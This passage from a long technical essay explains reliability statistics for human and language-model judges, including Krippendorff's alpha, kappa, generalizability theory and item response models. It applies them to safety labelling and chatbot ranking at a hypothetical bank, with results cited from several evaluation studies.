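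AC1 is therefore higher for the sample in which the advisers never agreed on an unsafe answer. Two people who each flagged five answers at random would also get an AC1 of about 0.9. AC1 is worth reporting because a large gap between it and alpha shows that the labels are skewed. But it is a poor replacement for alpha when the rare label is the one that matters, as it usually is in safety work.

### Graded scales and missing ratings

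The calculation so far is the *nominal* version of alpha, in which any two different labels count as a full disagreement. If the bank used a scale from 1 (dangerous) to 4 (safe), a 3 against a 4 should count for less than a 1 against a 4. The *ordinal* version weights each disagreement by the squared distance between the two grades. That distance is the number of ratings in the data at the grades between them, plus half the number at the two grades themselves. Two grades are therefore far apart if raters often used the grades between them.

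The choice of version can change alpha a great deal. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people rated 40 newspaper articles on how strong a political challenger seemed, from sure loser to likely winner. Nominal alpha was 0.48 and ordinal alpha was 0.76, because most disagreements were only one step apart. An evaluator should choose the version that suits the scale before seeing which gives the higher number. If the bank will turn its four grades into "release" or "hold back", it should also calculate alpha on those two labels, since a one-step disagreement across the cutoff changes the decision.

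Ratings are often missing because raters are busy and each sees only some of the answers. In the newspaper example, the five raters supplied only 159 of 200 possible ratings. Alpha uses whatever pairs of ratings exist. An answer with m ratings contributes m(m − 1) ordered pairs, each with weight 1/(m − 1), so every rating counts once. An answer with a single rating drops out. This method works well if ratings are missing for reasons unrelated to the answers. If raters skip the answers they find hard to judge, the remaining ratings will make agreement look higher than it is.

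### How Cohen's kappa differs

Cohen's kappa has the same form as PABAK and AC1, but it calculates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label. If one rater calls 80% of answers safe and the other 50%, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. Alpha instead calculates it from all the raters' labels pooled together. The original version of kappa works only for two raters and unordered labels.

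Hayes and Krippendorff object that, for the same amount of disagreement, kappa is higher when raters use the labels at different rates. Suppose two advisers agree that 50 answers are safe and 20 are unsafe, and disagree about 30. If each adviser calls 15 of those 30 unsafe, alpha and kappa are both 0.34. If the second adviser calls all 30 unsafe, alpha stays at 0.34 but kappa rises to 0.40. Kappa rises because the second adviser's strictness lowers the agreement expected by chance, so a systematic difference in standards makes the agreement look better.

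Kappa and alpha usually differ little in practice. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compares 21 judges with the reference labels of three benchmarks, and in its results the two statistics never differ by more than about 0.03. Correcting for chance at all matters much more than which of the two an evaluator uses to do it.

### Thresholds

Krippendorff's usual thresholds are 0.80 for reliable data and 0.667 for data that can support only tentative conclusions. He calls the 0.80 requirement "customary" in a passage quoted in Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate*. Reidsma and Carletta's *Reliability Measurement without Limits* traces the requirement to a remark he made in 1980 about content analysis, the systematic coding of texts such as news reports. He observed that when the reliability of such codes was below 0.80, correlations between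 two coded variables tended not to be statistically significant. He added that this held only if the disagreements were random.

To test other kinds of disagreement, Reidsma and Carletta simulated data with known correct labels, added coding errors, and trained a neural network on the result. When the errors were random, the network largely ignored them and did better against the true labels than against the faulty ones, so data with this kind of error can be usable even when kappa is below the 0.80 threshold. When the simulated coder overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its measured accuracy was too high. If the real pattern in the data was weak, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.80.

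The bank should therefore count how often each adviser gave the stricter label, as well as how often the two disagreed. Ten disagreements look like noise if each adviser was stricter in five, but if the same adviser was stricter in all ten, that suggests they apply a stricter standard. In that case, the two should compare their reasons before anyone labels more answers.

The estimate is also uncertain. For the newspaper articles, Hayes and Krippendorff recalculated alpha on 10,000 random resamples of the ratings and got a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The chance that the true value was below 0.80 was about 95%, and the chance that it was below 0.70 was about 1%. Whether those ratings are reliable enough depends on the threshold, which should depend on how much harm a wrong label would do. A bank that uses the labels to choose between two wordings of a greeting can accept less agreement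 than one that uses them to decide whether to release a chatbot.

### Agreement figures for model judges

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments and found that raw agreement was well above kappa for every judge. On MT-Bench, the gap ranged from 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at 0.511, but its raw agreement was 0.849.

They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about a third because a vote can go to either answer or to a tie. But correcting 0.849 for that much chance agreement lowers it only to 0.77. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out every pair that the human voters called a tie, while kappa includes them. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the gap averaged only about 10 points. Raw agreement does make judges look better than they are, but chance explains only part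 of the 33 to 41 point gap.

RewardBench also provides an extreme case of skewed labels. The standard way of loading it puts every preferred answer first, so the correct label is always "A" and kappa is 0 for every judge, however accurate. After Norman and colleagues shuffled the positions, kappa ranged from 0.616 to 0.898. In this case the zero was an artefact of the order, since the judges and answers stayed the same.

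A low kappa on MT-Bench may be due as much to the human votes as to the judges. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) compared human raters with one another on the 761 MT-Bench examples that had at least two human ratings. The raters had an accuracy of 0.827 but an alpha of only 0.478. Accuracy here is how often a rater matched the majority vote, which is easier than matching another rater because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority. Qwen 3, the best judge tested, had an accuracy of 0.719 and an alpha of 0.426 against the humans, so by alpha it agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with one another.

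It would make little sense to require an alpha of 0.80 from a judge on votes like these. The judges in the larger study generally did much better on JudgeBench, whose labels record whether an answer is objectively correct. Claude Opus 4.6's kappa rose from 0.489 on MT-Bench to 0.875 on JudgeBench, but Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 0.465 to 0.283.

Norman and colleagues also measured how consistent judges were across repeated runs. Qwen 3 8B had an alpha of 0.992, the highest of any judge they tested for consistency, but it also had the strongest position bias. They showed each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge without this bias would pick the first answer half the time, apart from ties. Qwen 3 8B's rate was 19 percentage points away from half. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.988 and a bias of 12.5 points. As with the judge stuck on "safe", agreement across runs is no evidence that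 the verdicts are right.

### Who is in the pool

Alpha assumes that raters work independently from the same instructions and that they are interchangeable, so another group of the same kind could take their place. These assumptions can't be checked from the formula. Alpha also counts every match as agreement, whatever produced it. High agreement is some evidence that the labels are right if raters make errors independently, because they will seldom make the same one. But when raters share a misconception, their errors match and raise alpha. Artstein and Poesio compare this to two witnesses who share a prejudice and are both wrong.

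Among human raters, alpha shows whether people of a certain kind give the same labels when they use the rubric, but not whether other people would agree with them. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that crowdworkers who rated summaries in SummEval had alphas of 0.48 to 0.51 with one another, depending on the criterion, but never more than 0.25 with experts. A single low alpha doesn't show whether the raters were careless or were careful but split between two ideas of safety.

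*Among judges*, alpha measures how much the labels depend on which judge the bank uses, not whether people would accept them. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are unsafe, ten because they recommend fraud and ten because they lack a warning. Three judges catch all the fraud and none of the missing warnings. Their labels are identical, so alpha is 1, even though they label half the unsafe answers safe. Such a shared failure is plausible, since the judges in the paired-edit test often missed the loss of a hedge. Judges that share training data or a developer are especially likely to share errors, and adding more of them to the pool would not reveal those errors.

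*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from 46 models with expert labels on 150 invented interviews with refugees. Several models agreed with the experts about as well as experienced human coders do, but models varied in how well they recognised needs expressed indirectly. An overall alpha can hide a weakness on the cases that matter most, even when it measures agreement with human raters.

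*With a judge added to the human pool*, alpha tests whether the judge behaves like one more rater. The result depends on which raters the bank includes. Suppose three advisers catch all 20 unsafe answers, so their alpha is 1. If the bank adds a judge that misses the ten answers without warnings, alpha for the group of four is 0.83, which is still above the 0.80 threshold because the advisers agree with one another. If the judge replaces one adviser, alpha is 0.76, and between the judge and a single adviser it is 0.61. The bank should report alpha between the judge and each adviser, along with the advisers' own alpha.

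He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, replaced each human rater in turn with a language model, recalculated alpha on resampled items, and tested whether the change was small enough to count as equivalence. The model passed on a set of film ratings (p = 0.004) but not on PolitiFact, a set of political fact-checks (p = 0.155). The PolitiFact result shows only that the data could not establish equivalence, not that the model differed from the humans. Passing can also be weak evidence when people hardly agree with one another, because a judge that labels at random may then leave alpha almost unchanged.

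## Separating the sources of error with generalizability theory

Alpha handles only one source of disagreement at a time. The bank could calculate separate alphas across judges, prompt wordings and repeated runs and still not know how these sources combine. Agreement across runs is the easiest to measure but can mislead the most, because a judge that overrates a text on one run tends to overrate it on the next. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) simulated 7,200 ratings of 120 short texts by three judges, with four wordings of the prompt and five runs of each combination. The median alpha across runs was 0.93. When Kishore also counted differences between judges and wordings as error, the reliability of a single rating fell to 0.74.

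Generalizability theory splits the variation in scores by source. Cronbach and three colleagues set it out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), and Brennan's textbook *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is the fullest modern treatment. Classical test theory divides a score into a true score and a single error term. In *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (1992) describes the newer theory as a way to separate that error term into its components. In the equation x_n = t + b + e_n, for example, the shift b was fixed because there was only one judge. With several judges, an evaluator can measure how much b varies between them, but still can't detect a shift they all share.

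### Choices before the arithmetic

The evaluator first decides what the scores should distinguish, called the *object of measurement*. Suppose the bank is now choosing among a dozen chatbots and has judges score the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 10. The objects are the chatbots. If the bank instead wanted to hold back individual bad answers, the objects would be the answers, and the same scores would need a different analysis.

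The *facets* are the conditions of measurement that could have been different, such as the questions, the judge, the prompt wording and the run. In a *crossed* design, every chatbot answers every question and every judge scores every answer. The evaluator has to decide which variations to allow. Kishore, for instance, considers a paraphrase that adds a criterion to be a new instrument rather than another wording of the same one. If the bank uses only one wording, its results hold only for that wording.

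A facet is *random* if the conditions in the study stand in for others that would have served as well, and *fixed* if the conclusions concern only the conditions in the study. Questions are usually random, because customers will ask different ones. How to treat judges is more debatable. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats wordings as random but judges as fixed, because evaluators choose judges deliberately and seldom want to generalize to a population of them. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) also treats judges as fixed. Its reference score is the average over a panel of five judges, so the choice of judge adds no error once all five have scored equally often, although any bias they share remains in the average.

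*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) treats judges as random. That suits the bank, which wants to find the most helpful chatbot regardless of which judge it uses. Treating judges as fixed would suit a team that tracks one product over time with the same judge.

If judges are random, the evaluator also has to define the *judge universe*, the set of judges it would accept as interchangeable. In Brennan's example, one investigator accepts college instructors with doctorates in English as essay raters, while another might want high school teachers and have little use for the first investigator's results. The bank might accept any current model that passed its paired-edit test.

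### A model of the scores

Anand writes the score that judge j gives system s on item i in run r as

X_sijr = μ + ν_s + ν_i + ν_j + ν_si + ν_sj + ν_ij + ν_sij + ν_r(sij)

Here μ is the overall average, and each ν is a departure from it. The variance of each ν is a *variance component*, written σ² with the same subscript, except that the variance of the last term is written σ²_e. The components add up to the total variance of the scores.

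| Component | What it measures | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| σ²_s | Differences between systems, averaged over items and judges | Some chatbots are more helpful than others. |
| σ²_i | Differences in how easy the items are | Every chatbot does better on overdrafts than on inheritance tax. |
| σ²_j | Differences in the judges' severity | One judge gives lower scores throughout. |
| σ²_si | How far the systems' order changes with the item | One chatbot is good on pensions and weak on debt. |
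| σ²_sj | How far the systems' order changes with the judge | One judge favours the chatbot that writes in bullet points. |
| σ²_ij | How far a judge's severity depends on the item | One judge is strict about tax questions. |
| σ²_sij | What is peculiar to one system, item and judge together | One judge underrates one chatbot's answer about annuities. |
| σ²_e | Variation between runs | The same judge gives the same answer a 7 and then an 8. |

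With a single run, the evaluator cannot separate σ²_sij from σ²_e and has to treat them as one residual. Anand therefore ran each judge three times. Similarly, if each chatbot answers each question only once, chance variation in the wording of its answer becomes part of σ²_si.

### Error in rankings and error in levels

When the bank ranks its chatbots, a severe judge does no harm, because it lowers every chatbot's score by the same amount. The same goes for a hard question. Only the components that involve the system can change the order. Averaging over n_i items, n_j judges and n_r runs leaves a *relative error variance* of

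σ²_δ = σ²_si/n_i + σ²_sj/n_j + σ²_sij/(n_i n_j) + σ²_e/(n_i n_j n_r)

The *generalizability coefficient* is the share of the variance in the systems' average scores that reflects real differences between them:

G = σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_δ)

A severe judge does matter if the bank will release any chatbot that averages at least 8. The *absolute error variance* adds the components that move every system's score together:

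σ²_Δ = σ²_δ + σ²_i/n_i + σ²_j/n_j + σ²_ij/(n_i n_j)

Replacing σ²_δ with σ²_Δ in the formula for G gives the *index of dependability*, Φ, which is never higher than G. The bank originally argued for a release on the basis of 93 "safe" labels. That argument depended on the level of the score, so absolute error is the relevant kind.

Both coefficients are shares, and the bank may prefer an answer in points. If two systems are equally good, the difference between their average scores has a variance of 2σ²_δ, because each average has its own error. The *minimum detectable difference*,

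MDD = 1.96 √(2σ²_δ)

is the gap that two equally good systems would exceed only about 5% of the time. The name is a little generous. If the true difference were exactly this size, a study would detect it only about half the time, and for an 80% chance the true difference would have to be about 1.4 times as large.

### A design study

An evaluator first runs a *generalizability study*, which estimates the components from a pilot in which several judges score every answer. A *design study* then puts those estimates into the formulas to predict how well other numbers of items and judges would work.

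Suppose the bank's pilot gives variances of 0.30 for system, 0.60 for system-by-item, 0.20 for system-by-judge and 1.00 for the residual, with one run per judge. For Φ, suppose also that the variances are 0.50 for item, 0.30 for judge and 0.15 for item-by-judge. With 30 questions and one judge,

σ²_δ = 0.60/30 + 0.20/1 + 1.00/30 = 0.253

G = 0.30/(0.30 + 0.253) = 0.54

| Questions | Judges | σ²_δ | G | MDD, in points | Φ |
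|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.253 | 0.54 | 1.40 | 0.34 |
| 90 | 1 | 0.218 | 0.58 | 1.29 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.098 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.067 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.200 | 0.60 | 1.24 | 0.38 |

Ninety questions with one judge and 30 questions with three judges both take 90 judgments per chatbot, but adding judges raises G to 0.75, while adding questions raises it only to 0.58. Even with five judges, Φ is only 0.68, so the bank could rank its chatbots fairly well but couldn't yet say with much confidence that one of them deserves an 8.

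The advice depends on the sizes of the variance components. In Brennan's example of a writing test, the variance was 0.15 for person-by-topic and 0.04 for person-by-rater, so adding essay topics reduced the error faster than adding raters.

### The single-judge ceiling

The last row of the table follows from the formula for relative error. Setting n_j to 1 gives

σ²_δ = σ²_si/n_i + σ²_sj + σ²_sij/n_i + σ²_e/(n_i n_r)

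As the number of items grows, every term with n_i under it shrinks towards zero. The term σ²_sj has no n_i, so it stays as it is, and G approaches

σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sj) = 0.30/(0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60

If a judge's scores are biased toward one chatbot's style, adding questions measures that bias more precisely but doesn't remove it. G also rises more slowly as it nears its ceiling. The bank would need about 93 questions to reach 0.58, 189 to reach 0.59, and about 1,900 to reach 0.599. Repeated runs help even less. Even if the whole residual came from run-to-run variation, unlimited runs of the judge on the 30 questions would raise G from 0.54 to only 0.58.

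With n_j judges the ceiling is σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sj/n_j), which is 0.82 for three judges. Anand notes that this is standard algebra, though evaluators rarely apply it to judge models. The ceiling depends on the judge universe, so a coefficient can't be interpreted without knowing which judges that universe includes. On questions from MT-Bench, the ceiling was 0.600 across nine judges, including a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a second copy of another judge. Across the six current models it was 0.798. The ceiling also depends on the scoring method, and Anand found that it was far higher when judges compared pairs of answers.

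With only one judge, the bank would not notice the ceiling. It would have no second judge's scores to compare, so the judge's tastes would look like real differences between chatbots. On average, the bank would estimate a system variance of 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 and report a G of 0.50/(0.50 + 0.053), or 0.90. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this "the problem of one" and discusses automated essay scorers as a case of it. Repeating the study would not help, because five studies, each with a different single judge, would each tend to give about 0.90, and so would their average. A smaller side study in which two or more judges score the same answers can separate the two variances, at least roughly.

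The 0.90 is correct for a narrower claim, that this judge would produce much the same ranking with other questions. If the bank reports the 0.90, it should say that the ranking is one judge's opinion.

### What moves the coefficient

G can be low because the systems barely differ, even when the judges agree. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), G was 0.60 on one safety measure because nearly all the systems scored close to the maximum. If the bank's dozen chatbots were more alike, with a system variance of 0.05, 30 questions and three judges would give a G of 0.34 instead of 0.75. The minimum detectable difference would still be 0.87 points, because its formula does not include the system variance, σ²_s. The minimum detectable difference is also easier to estimate. Anand's margin of error was about 7% for it and more than 100%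 for the system variance, which was estimated from only 42 systems.

Like alpha, G can be high because the judges share a bias. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into all three simulated judges. With four wordings and three judges, the coefficient was 0.93, and the average score agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. Neither figure revealed the bias, because anything that all the judges reward counts as a real difference under the theory. Kishore found the bias only by testing whether the gap between the judges' scores and the human scores grew with text length.

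### When single responses are the object

Suppose the bank wants to use judges to block unhelpful answers before customers see them, or to pick good answers for training. It now needs a dependable score for each response. The differences between questions and between chatbots are no longer error, since a weak answer to a hard question is still a weak answer. With the same components, the variance between responses is

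σ²_s + σ²_i + σ²_si = 0.30 + 0.50 + 0.60 = 1.40

The relative error for one judge is everything that makes judges order the responses differently:

σ²_sj + σ²_ij + residual = 0.20 + 0.15 + 1.00 = 1.35

G is 1.40/2.75, or 0.51, with one judge, and 0.76 with three. These are close to the values for systems, but the residual now makes up about three quarters of the error, compared with about an eighth when each system's score was an average over 30 questions. The number of questions is no longer in the formula, because scoring other answers doesn't make this answer's score more reliable. Only more judges, wordings or runs can do that. Blocking an answer also requires a pass mark, so the judges' severity counts as error too, and Φ with one judge is 0.46.

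Kishore's simulation of single responses shows how to divide a fixed number of calls among judges, wordings and runs. One judge with one wording gave a G of 0.74, and running that combination five times raised it only to 0.78. Four calls gave 0.84 when they were used for four wordings with one judge, and 0.88 when they were used for two wordings with each of two judges. The data are invented, so the figures illustrate the calculation and are not evidence about real judges.

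### Statistics that describe the responses

Some reliability statistics can be calculated with one judge, one prompt and no human labels. Zhu tested three of them on his short science answers, including KR-20, which had come out at about 0.52 for both the judge's verdicts and the error-free ones. In generalizability terms, KR-20 treats the answers as the object of measurement and the ten lines of each checklist as the only facet. With only one judge and one prompt, the variance due to the judge can't be estimated separately, so the judge's errors get mixed into the variation between answers, the variation between checklist lines, or the residual.

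To see what does change KR-20, Zhu simulated sets of answers and held the judge's error rate at the 4.72% he had measured. KR-20 ranged from 0.01, when all the answers were about equally complete, to 0.68, when some were nearly empty and others nearly full. A judge that was wrong 20% of the time had a KR-20 of 0.457 on one set, slightly higher than the 0.451 for a judge that was wrong 10% of the time on a less varied set.

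The near-match between the judge and perfect scoring was partly luck. If the judge's errors had been independent, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470, but the errors clustered within answers, which raised it to 0.52. A judge whose errors cluster can therefore look more consistent than one that makes the same number of errors at random.

Another statistic was a version of Φ for decisions with a pass mark. It compares squared distances from the pass mark and is not a rate of correct decisions, although it is easy to mistake for one. With a pass mark of five lines out of ten, the judge's pass-or-fail decisions were right 92.8% of the time, but the index was 0.600. It was even lower, 0.543, on the error-free labels.

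Zhu proposes calculating every such statistic on the gold labels as well. If perfect scoring gives about the same value, the evaluator learns little about the judge from it. The check works best when the evaluator knows the right labels, as Zhu did. The bank's only "gold" safety labels would be the advisers' ratings, so a match would be harder to interpret. An evaluator without gold labels can instead vary the scorer, by having several judges score the same answers or by rewording the instructions.

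### Item response models

Generalizability theory treats scores as distances, so a step from 1 to 2 counts the same as a step from 4 to 5. *Item response theory*, another tool from educational testing, drops that assumption. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, give each answer a hidden quality θ and model the chance that a judge, under prompt wording v, gives it a score of at least k:

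P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_v(θ − b_vk)))

The threshold b_vk is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of scoring k or more, and a_v is how sharply the judge separates answers on either side of it. A judge that rarely gives a 5 has a high top threshold, so the scarcity of 5s does not lower the estimated quality of the answers. Choi and colleagues fitted the model to one judge at a time under four versions of the prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks, and a paraphrase. Each version has its own a and b, but an answer's θ is the same across all four.

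The model is useful for seeing how a judge uses its scale or how rewording affects its scores. A design study is a more direct way to decide how many judges and questions to use. Choi and colleagues also fitted each judge separately, so their model doesn't estimate σ²_sj, the component that causes the ceiling.

They summarize each judge with a *marginal reliability*, the variance of the estimated qualities divided by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty of the estimates. They consider values above 0.7 acceptable and say a low value suggests the model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu objects that this value, like KR-20, depends on how much the answers differ, so a capable judge would fall below 0.7 on answers of nearly equal quality.

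Choi and colleagues' results support the objection. All seven judges scored between 0.34 and 0.53 when judging whether replies were understandable, but six of the seven scored at least 0.71 when judging how natural the same replies sounded. The low scores probably arose because nearly all the replies were understandable, which left little variation to detect, since it is unlikely that all seven judges can assess naturalness but not understandability. The objection does not undermine Choi and colleagues' separate measure of consistency across prompts, and Zhu credits them with coming closest among similar papers to measuring the scorer.

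### Practical traps

Repeated runs may return copies of earlier judgments instead of new ones. The service Anand used to call the judges stored each response and returned it when the same request came in again. At first, 99.8% of the repeated judgments were copies, so the run-to-run variance appeared to be zero. Anand noticed because the copies had the same response identifiers. The bank should turn off such caching, or at least log the identifiers.

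A less visible problem is that a variance estimated from only a few judges is imprecise. In Kishore's simulation, the variance in severity between three judges was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The interval for the response-by-judge variance was much narrower, from 0.126 to 0.191, because 120 responses contributed to it. But that interval holds only if the three judges are a random draw from the judge universe, and three models from one developer would not be. Prompt wordings are easier to add, and Kishore recommends six to ten. An evaluator who cannot add judges can treat the available ones as fixed and limit the claim to those judges.

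Estimates of variance can also come out negative, although a variance cannot be. The usual method estimates most components by subtraction. In a simple design with one judge, one run and n_i questions, the system variance is

σ²_s = (MS_s − MS_si)/n_i

where MS_s measures the spread of the systems' averages and MS_si measures the scatter that remains after allowing for systems and questions. If the systems hardly differ, chance can make MS_s the smaller of the two. NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025) suggests that a larger sample may solve the problem, and notes that researchers often set negative estimates to zero. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, did so before calculating its coefficients. Raising only the negative estimates biases the total upwards, so Anand used zeros when reporting each component's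 share of the variance but kept the raw values when calculating relative error.

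## Which sources of error dominate

The variances in the bank's pilot were hypothetical, but researchers have measured real ones in several settings. In most of them, disagreement between judges adds more error than rewording the prompt or running the judge again. How much more depends on what the scores are for. The same kind of analysis can find different main sources of error when the goal is to estimate a rate of safe answers, rank chatbots or grade essays.

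### Labelling answers safe or unsafe

Messing studied the bank's original task, labelling answers as safe or unsafe. He took three prompts for each of the 12 kinds of hazard in AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and had four chatbots answer them. He dropped three refusals, which left 141 items, each a prompt with one answer. Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) labelled every item eight times under each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. The 50,760 labels cost about $12.

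Items were the object of measurement. Item-by-judge disagreement made up 43.9% of the variance, while prompt wording and temperature each made up less than 5%. The judges disagreed much more about which items were safe than about how many were. For example, two judges might each label 94 of the bank's 100 answers safe but reject a different six. The bank would report the same rate with either judge but block different answers.

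About 94% of the labels were "safe", and the judges were unanimous on most items. A small number of disputed items therefore produced most of the disagreement, and the share of variance due to disagreement depends heavily on the statistical model. Messing's main analysis is linear, so it treats the labels as zeros and ones. He also fitted a logistic model, which uses log-odds.

| Source of variance | Linear model | Logistic model |
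|---|---|---|
| Item-by-judge disagreement | 44.2% | 87.0% |
| Residual, including run-to-run variation | 28.5% | 1.8% |
| Differences between items within a hazard | 17.9% | 7.2% |
| Differences between hazards | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Item-by-wording | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Everything else | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The 44.2% differs slightly from the 43.9% because it leaves out the fixed effects of judge and temperature. The share doubles because the log-odds scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The step from 94% to 99% safe is about nine times as large on that scale as the step from 50% to 55%. Item-by-judge disagreement is the largest source of error in both models, but neither percentage would apply to a benchmark where half the answers are unsafe.

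One of the three original judges was a small model, which might explain the disagreement, so Messing tried other judges on 24 items. Item-by-judge disagreement accounted for 60.6% of the variance with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, 28.3% with three models with downloadable weights, and 23.8% with the original three. The original judges' share was 43.9% on the larger set, so this figure can vary a lot in a sample of 24 items. The result is weak evidence that stronger judges disagree more, but it counts against the idea that using them would eliminate the disagreement.

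Messing treats the low figure for prompt wording as a lower bound. A language model wrote the alternative wordings as paraphrases of one instruction, so the figure shows only that paraphrasing has little effect. Using a different rubric could still have a large one.

### Confidence intervals that are too narrow

An ordinary confidence interval for a rate of safe answers reflects only the spread of labels across items. Messing calculated a 95% interval for each of the 45 combinations of judge, wording and temperature, and checked whether it contained the average over all 45. Only 80% of the intervals did, compared with 93% when he added the other sources of variance.

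Adding items can make an ordinary confidence interval less likely to contain the right value, because the interval narrows around the rate that one judge gives under one wording. In Messing's simulation, ordinary intervals contained the right value 45% of the time with 20 items and 5% with 2,000. Messing rescaled the variances to make the effect easy to see, so only its direction applies to real benchmarks. The ordinary interval is still suitable for estimating how the same judge would label more answers under the same prompt.

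Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight runs would cut it by only another 3%, at 120 times the original cost. Much of the 49% comes from the larger budget. At the original cost, using more judges and fewer items would cut the standard error by 9%.

In an estimated rate, item-by-judge disagreement averages out over items as well as judges. Doubling the number of items reduced the variance of the estimated rate by 38.7%, more than any other single change Messing considered. But the bank can't add items when it has to decide whether to block one particular answer.

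### Ranking systems

Messing's items came from four chatbots, but his statistical model has no term for the chatbot. If a judge preferred one chatbot's style, that preference would be counted as item-by-judge disagreement. It would then appear to average out over items, even though adding items would not remove it from a ranking of chatbots.

Anand separated this preference from the rest by making the system the object of measurement. He tested 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations). Nine judges each scored the answers three times on a scale from 0 to 5, for about 350,000 judgments. The questions came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 (another benchmark of open-ended requests) and a set Anand had screened for questions that separate systems well. He used a slightly different group of systems for the screened set.

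The table gives the single-judge ceiling for each set and the number of judges needed for a generalizability coefficient of 0.8 with 30 questions and three runs. The set of six current judges excludes the weak model, the outdated one and the duplicate.

| Questions | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed, from the nine | Judges needed, from the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
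| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Screened set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

With current judges, one judge can be enough on three of the four sets. MT-Bench falls just short of 0.8, but its 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so the true value may reach 0.8. The Arena-Hard figures rest on only 17 questions. The estimate of how many extra questions are needed to make up for having one judge instead of two is more secure. On AlpacaEval 2, with judges from the full panel, one judge needed 153 questions to match two judges with 30.

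Extra runs helped even less. Anand calculated the best split between questions, judges and runs for several budgets, and the best number of runs was always one. With 120 calls per system on MT-Bench, for example, the best design was 30 questions, four judges and one run.

### Changing the rubric

Anand had used his own general rubric for all four sets. To test its effect, he rescored the MT-Bench answers with the benchmark's own instructions, its scale of 1 to 10, and its reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. He compared the two methods on the 38 systems, 33 questions and eight judges common to both. With the benchmark's method, the share of variance due to real differences between systems rose from 4.8% to 8.4%, and the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798. The number of judges needed for a coefficient of 0.8 fell from 18 to three.

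The minimum detectable difference fell only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.56 points on a common scale of 0 to 5. Most of the improvement therefore came from a wider spread between the systems' scores, and only a little from lower error. Anand changed the instructions, the scale and the reference answers together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped. It does show that the choice of rubric can matter more than several extra judges, even though paraphrasing a rubric hardly matters.

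### Rating one answer or comparing two

In a pairwise trial, Anand's judges compared each system's answer with one from a fixed baseline model and picked the better one. Combining both presentation orders gave a single-judge ceiling of 0.986.

This may be partly because judges use rating scales differently. Suppose one judge gives three chatbots average scores of 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0, and another gives them 1.0, 3.0 and 5.0. The judges agree on the order, but the formula counts the different gaps as system-by-judge variance. Much of that difference disappears if each judge only says which answer is better.

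The trial was small, with 11 systems, 19 questions and four judges in the combined analysis, and the 95% interval for the ceiling runs from 0.934 to 1. Its lower end is well above the ceilings for ratings by all nine judges, but only slightly above the 0.918 that the six current judges reached on Arena-Hard. Pairwise comparison could therefore be only modestly better than a good rubric with good judges.

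Pairwise comparison also introduces position bias. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when the same answer came second. The shift varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25, so subtracting a constant would not remove it. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results balances the bias but doubles the number of calls.

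Messing found the opposite pattern when judges assessed 150 answers to political questions for how conservative they were. Sources involving the judge made up 14.5% of the variance when the judges rated answers from 1 to 5, and about half when they compared pairs. Position bias probably contributed to the larger share. In the pilot, the judges chose the second answer about 81% of the time, and after Messing balanced the order and adjusted for it, they still chose it 66% of the time. The judges also differed widely. Depending on the settings, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first answer in 5% to 15% of comparisons and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 55% to 71%.

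The two studies also measured different things. Messing looked at individual pairs of answers, so a disagreement over two nearly equal answers counts in full. Anand averaged over many questions for each system, so most such disagreements cancel out. If the bank wants to rank chatbots, Anand's result is more relevant, provided the bank shows each pair in both orders.

### Published improvements and detectable differences

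Anand also asked whether reported improvements are large enough for the benchmarks to detect. He found 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points after conversion to a scale of 0 to 5. With one judge and the benchmark's full 80 questions, the minimum detectable difference was 0.54 points, which is larger than any of the 17 improvements.

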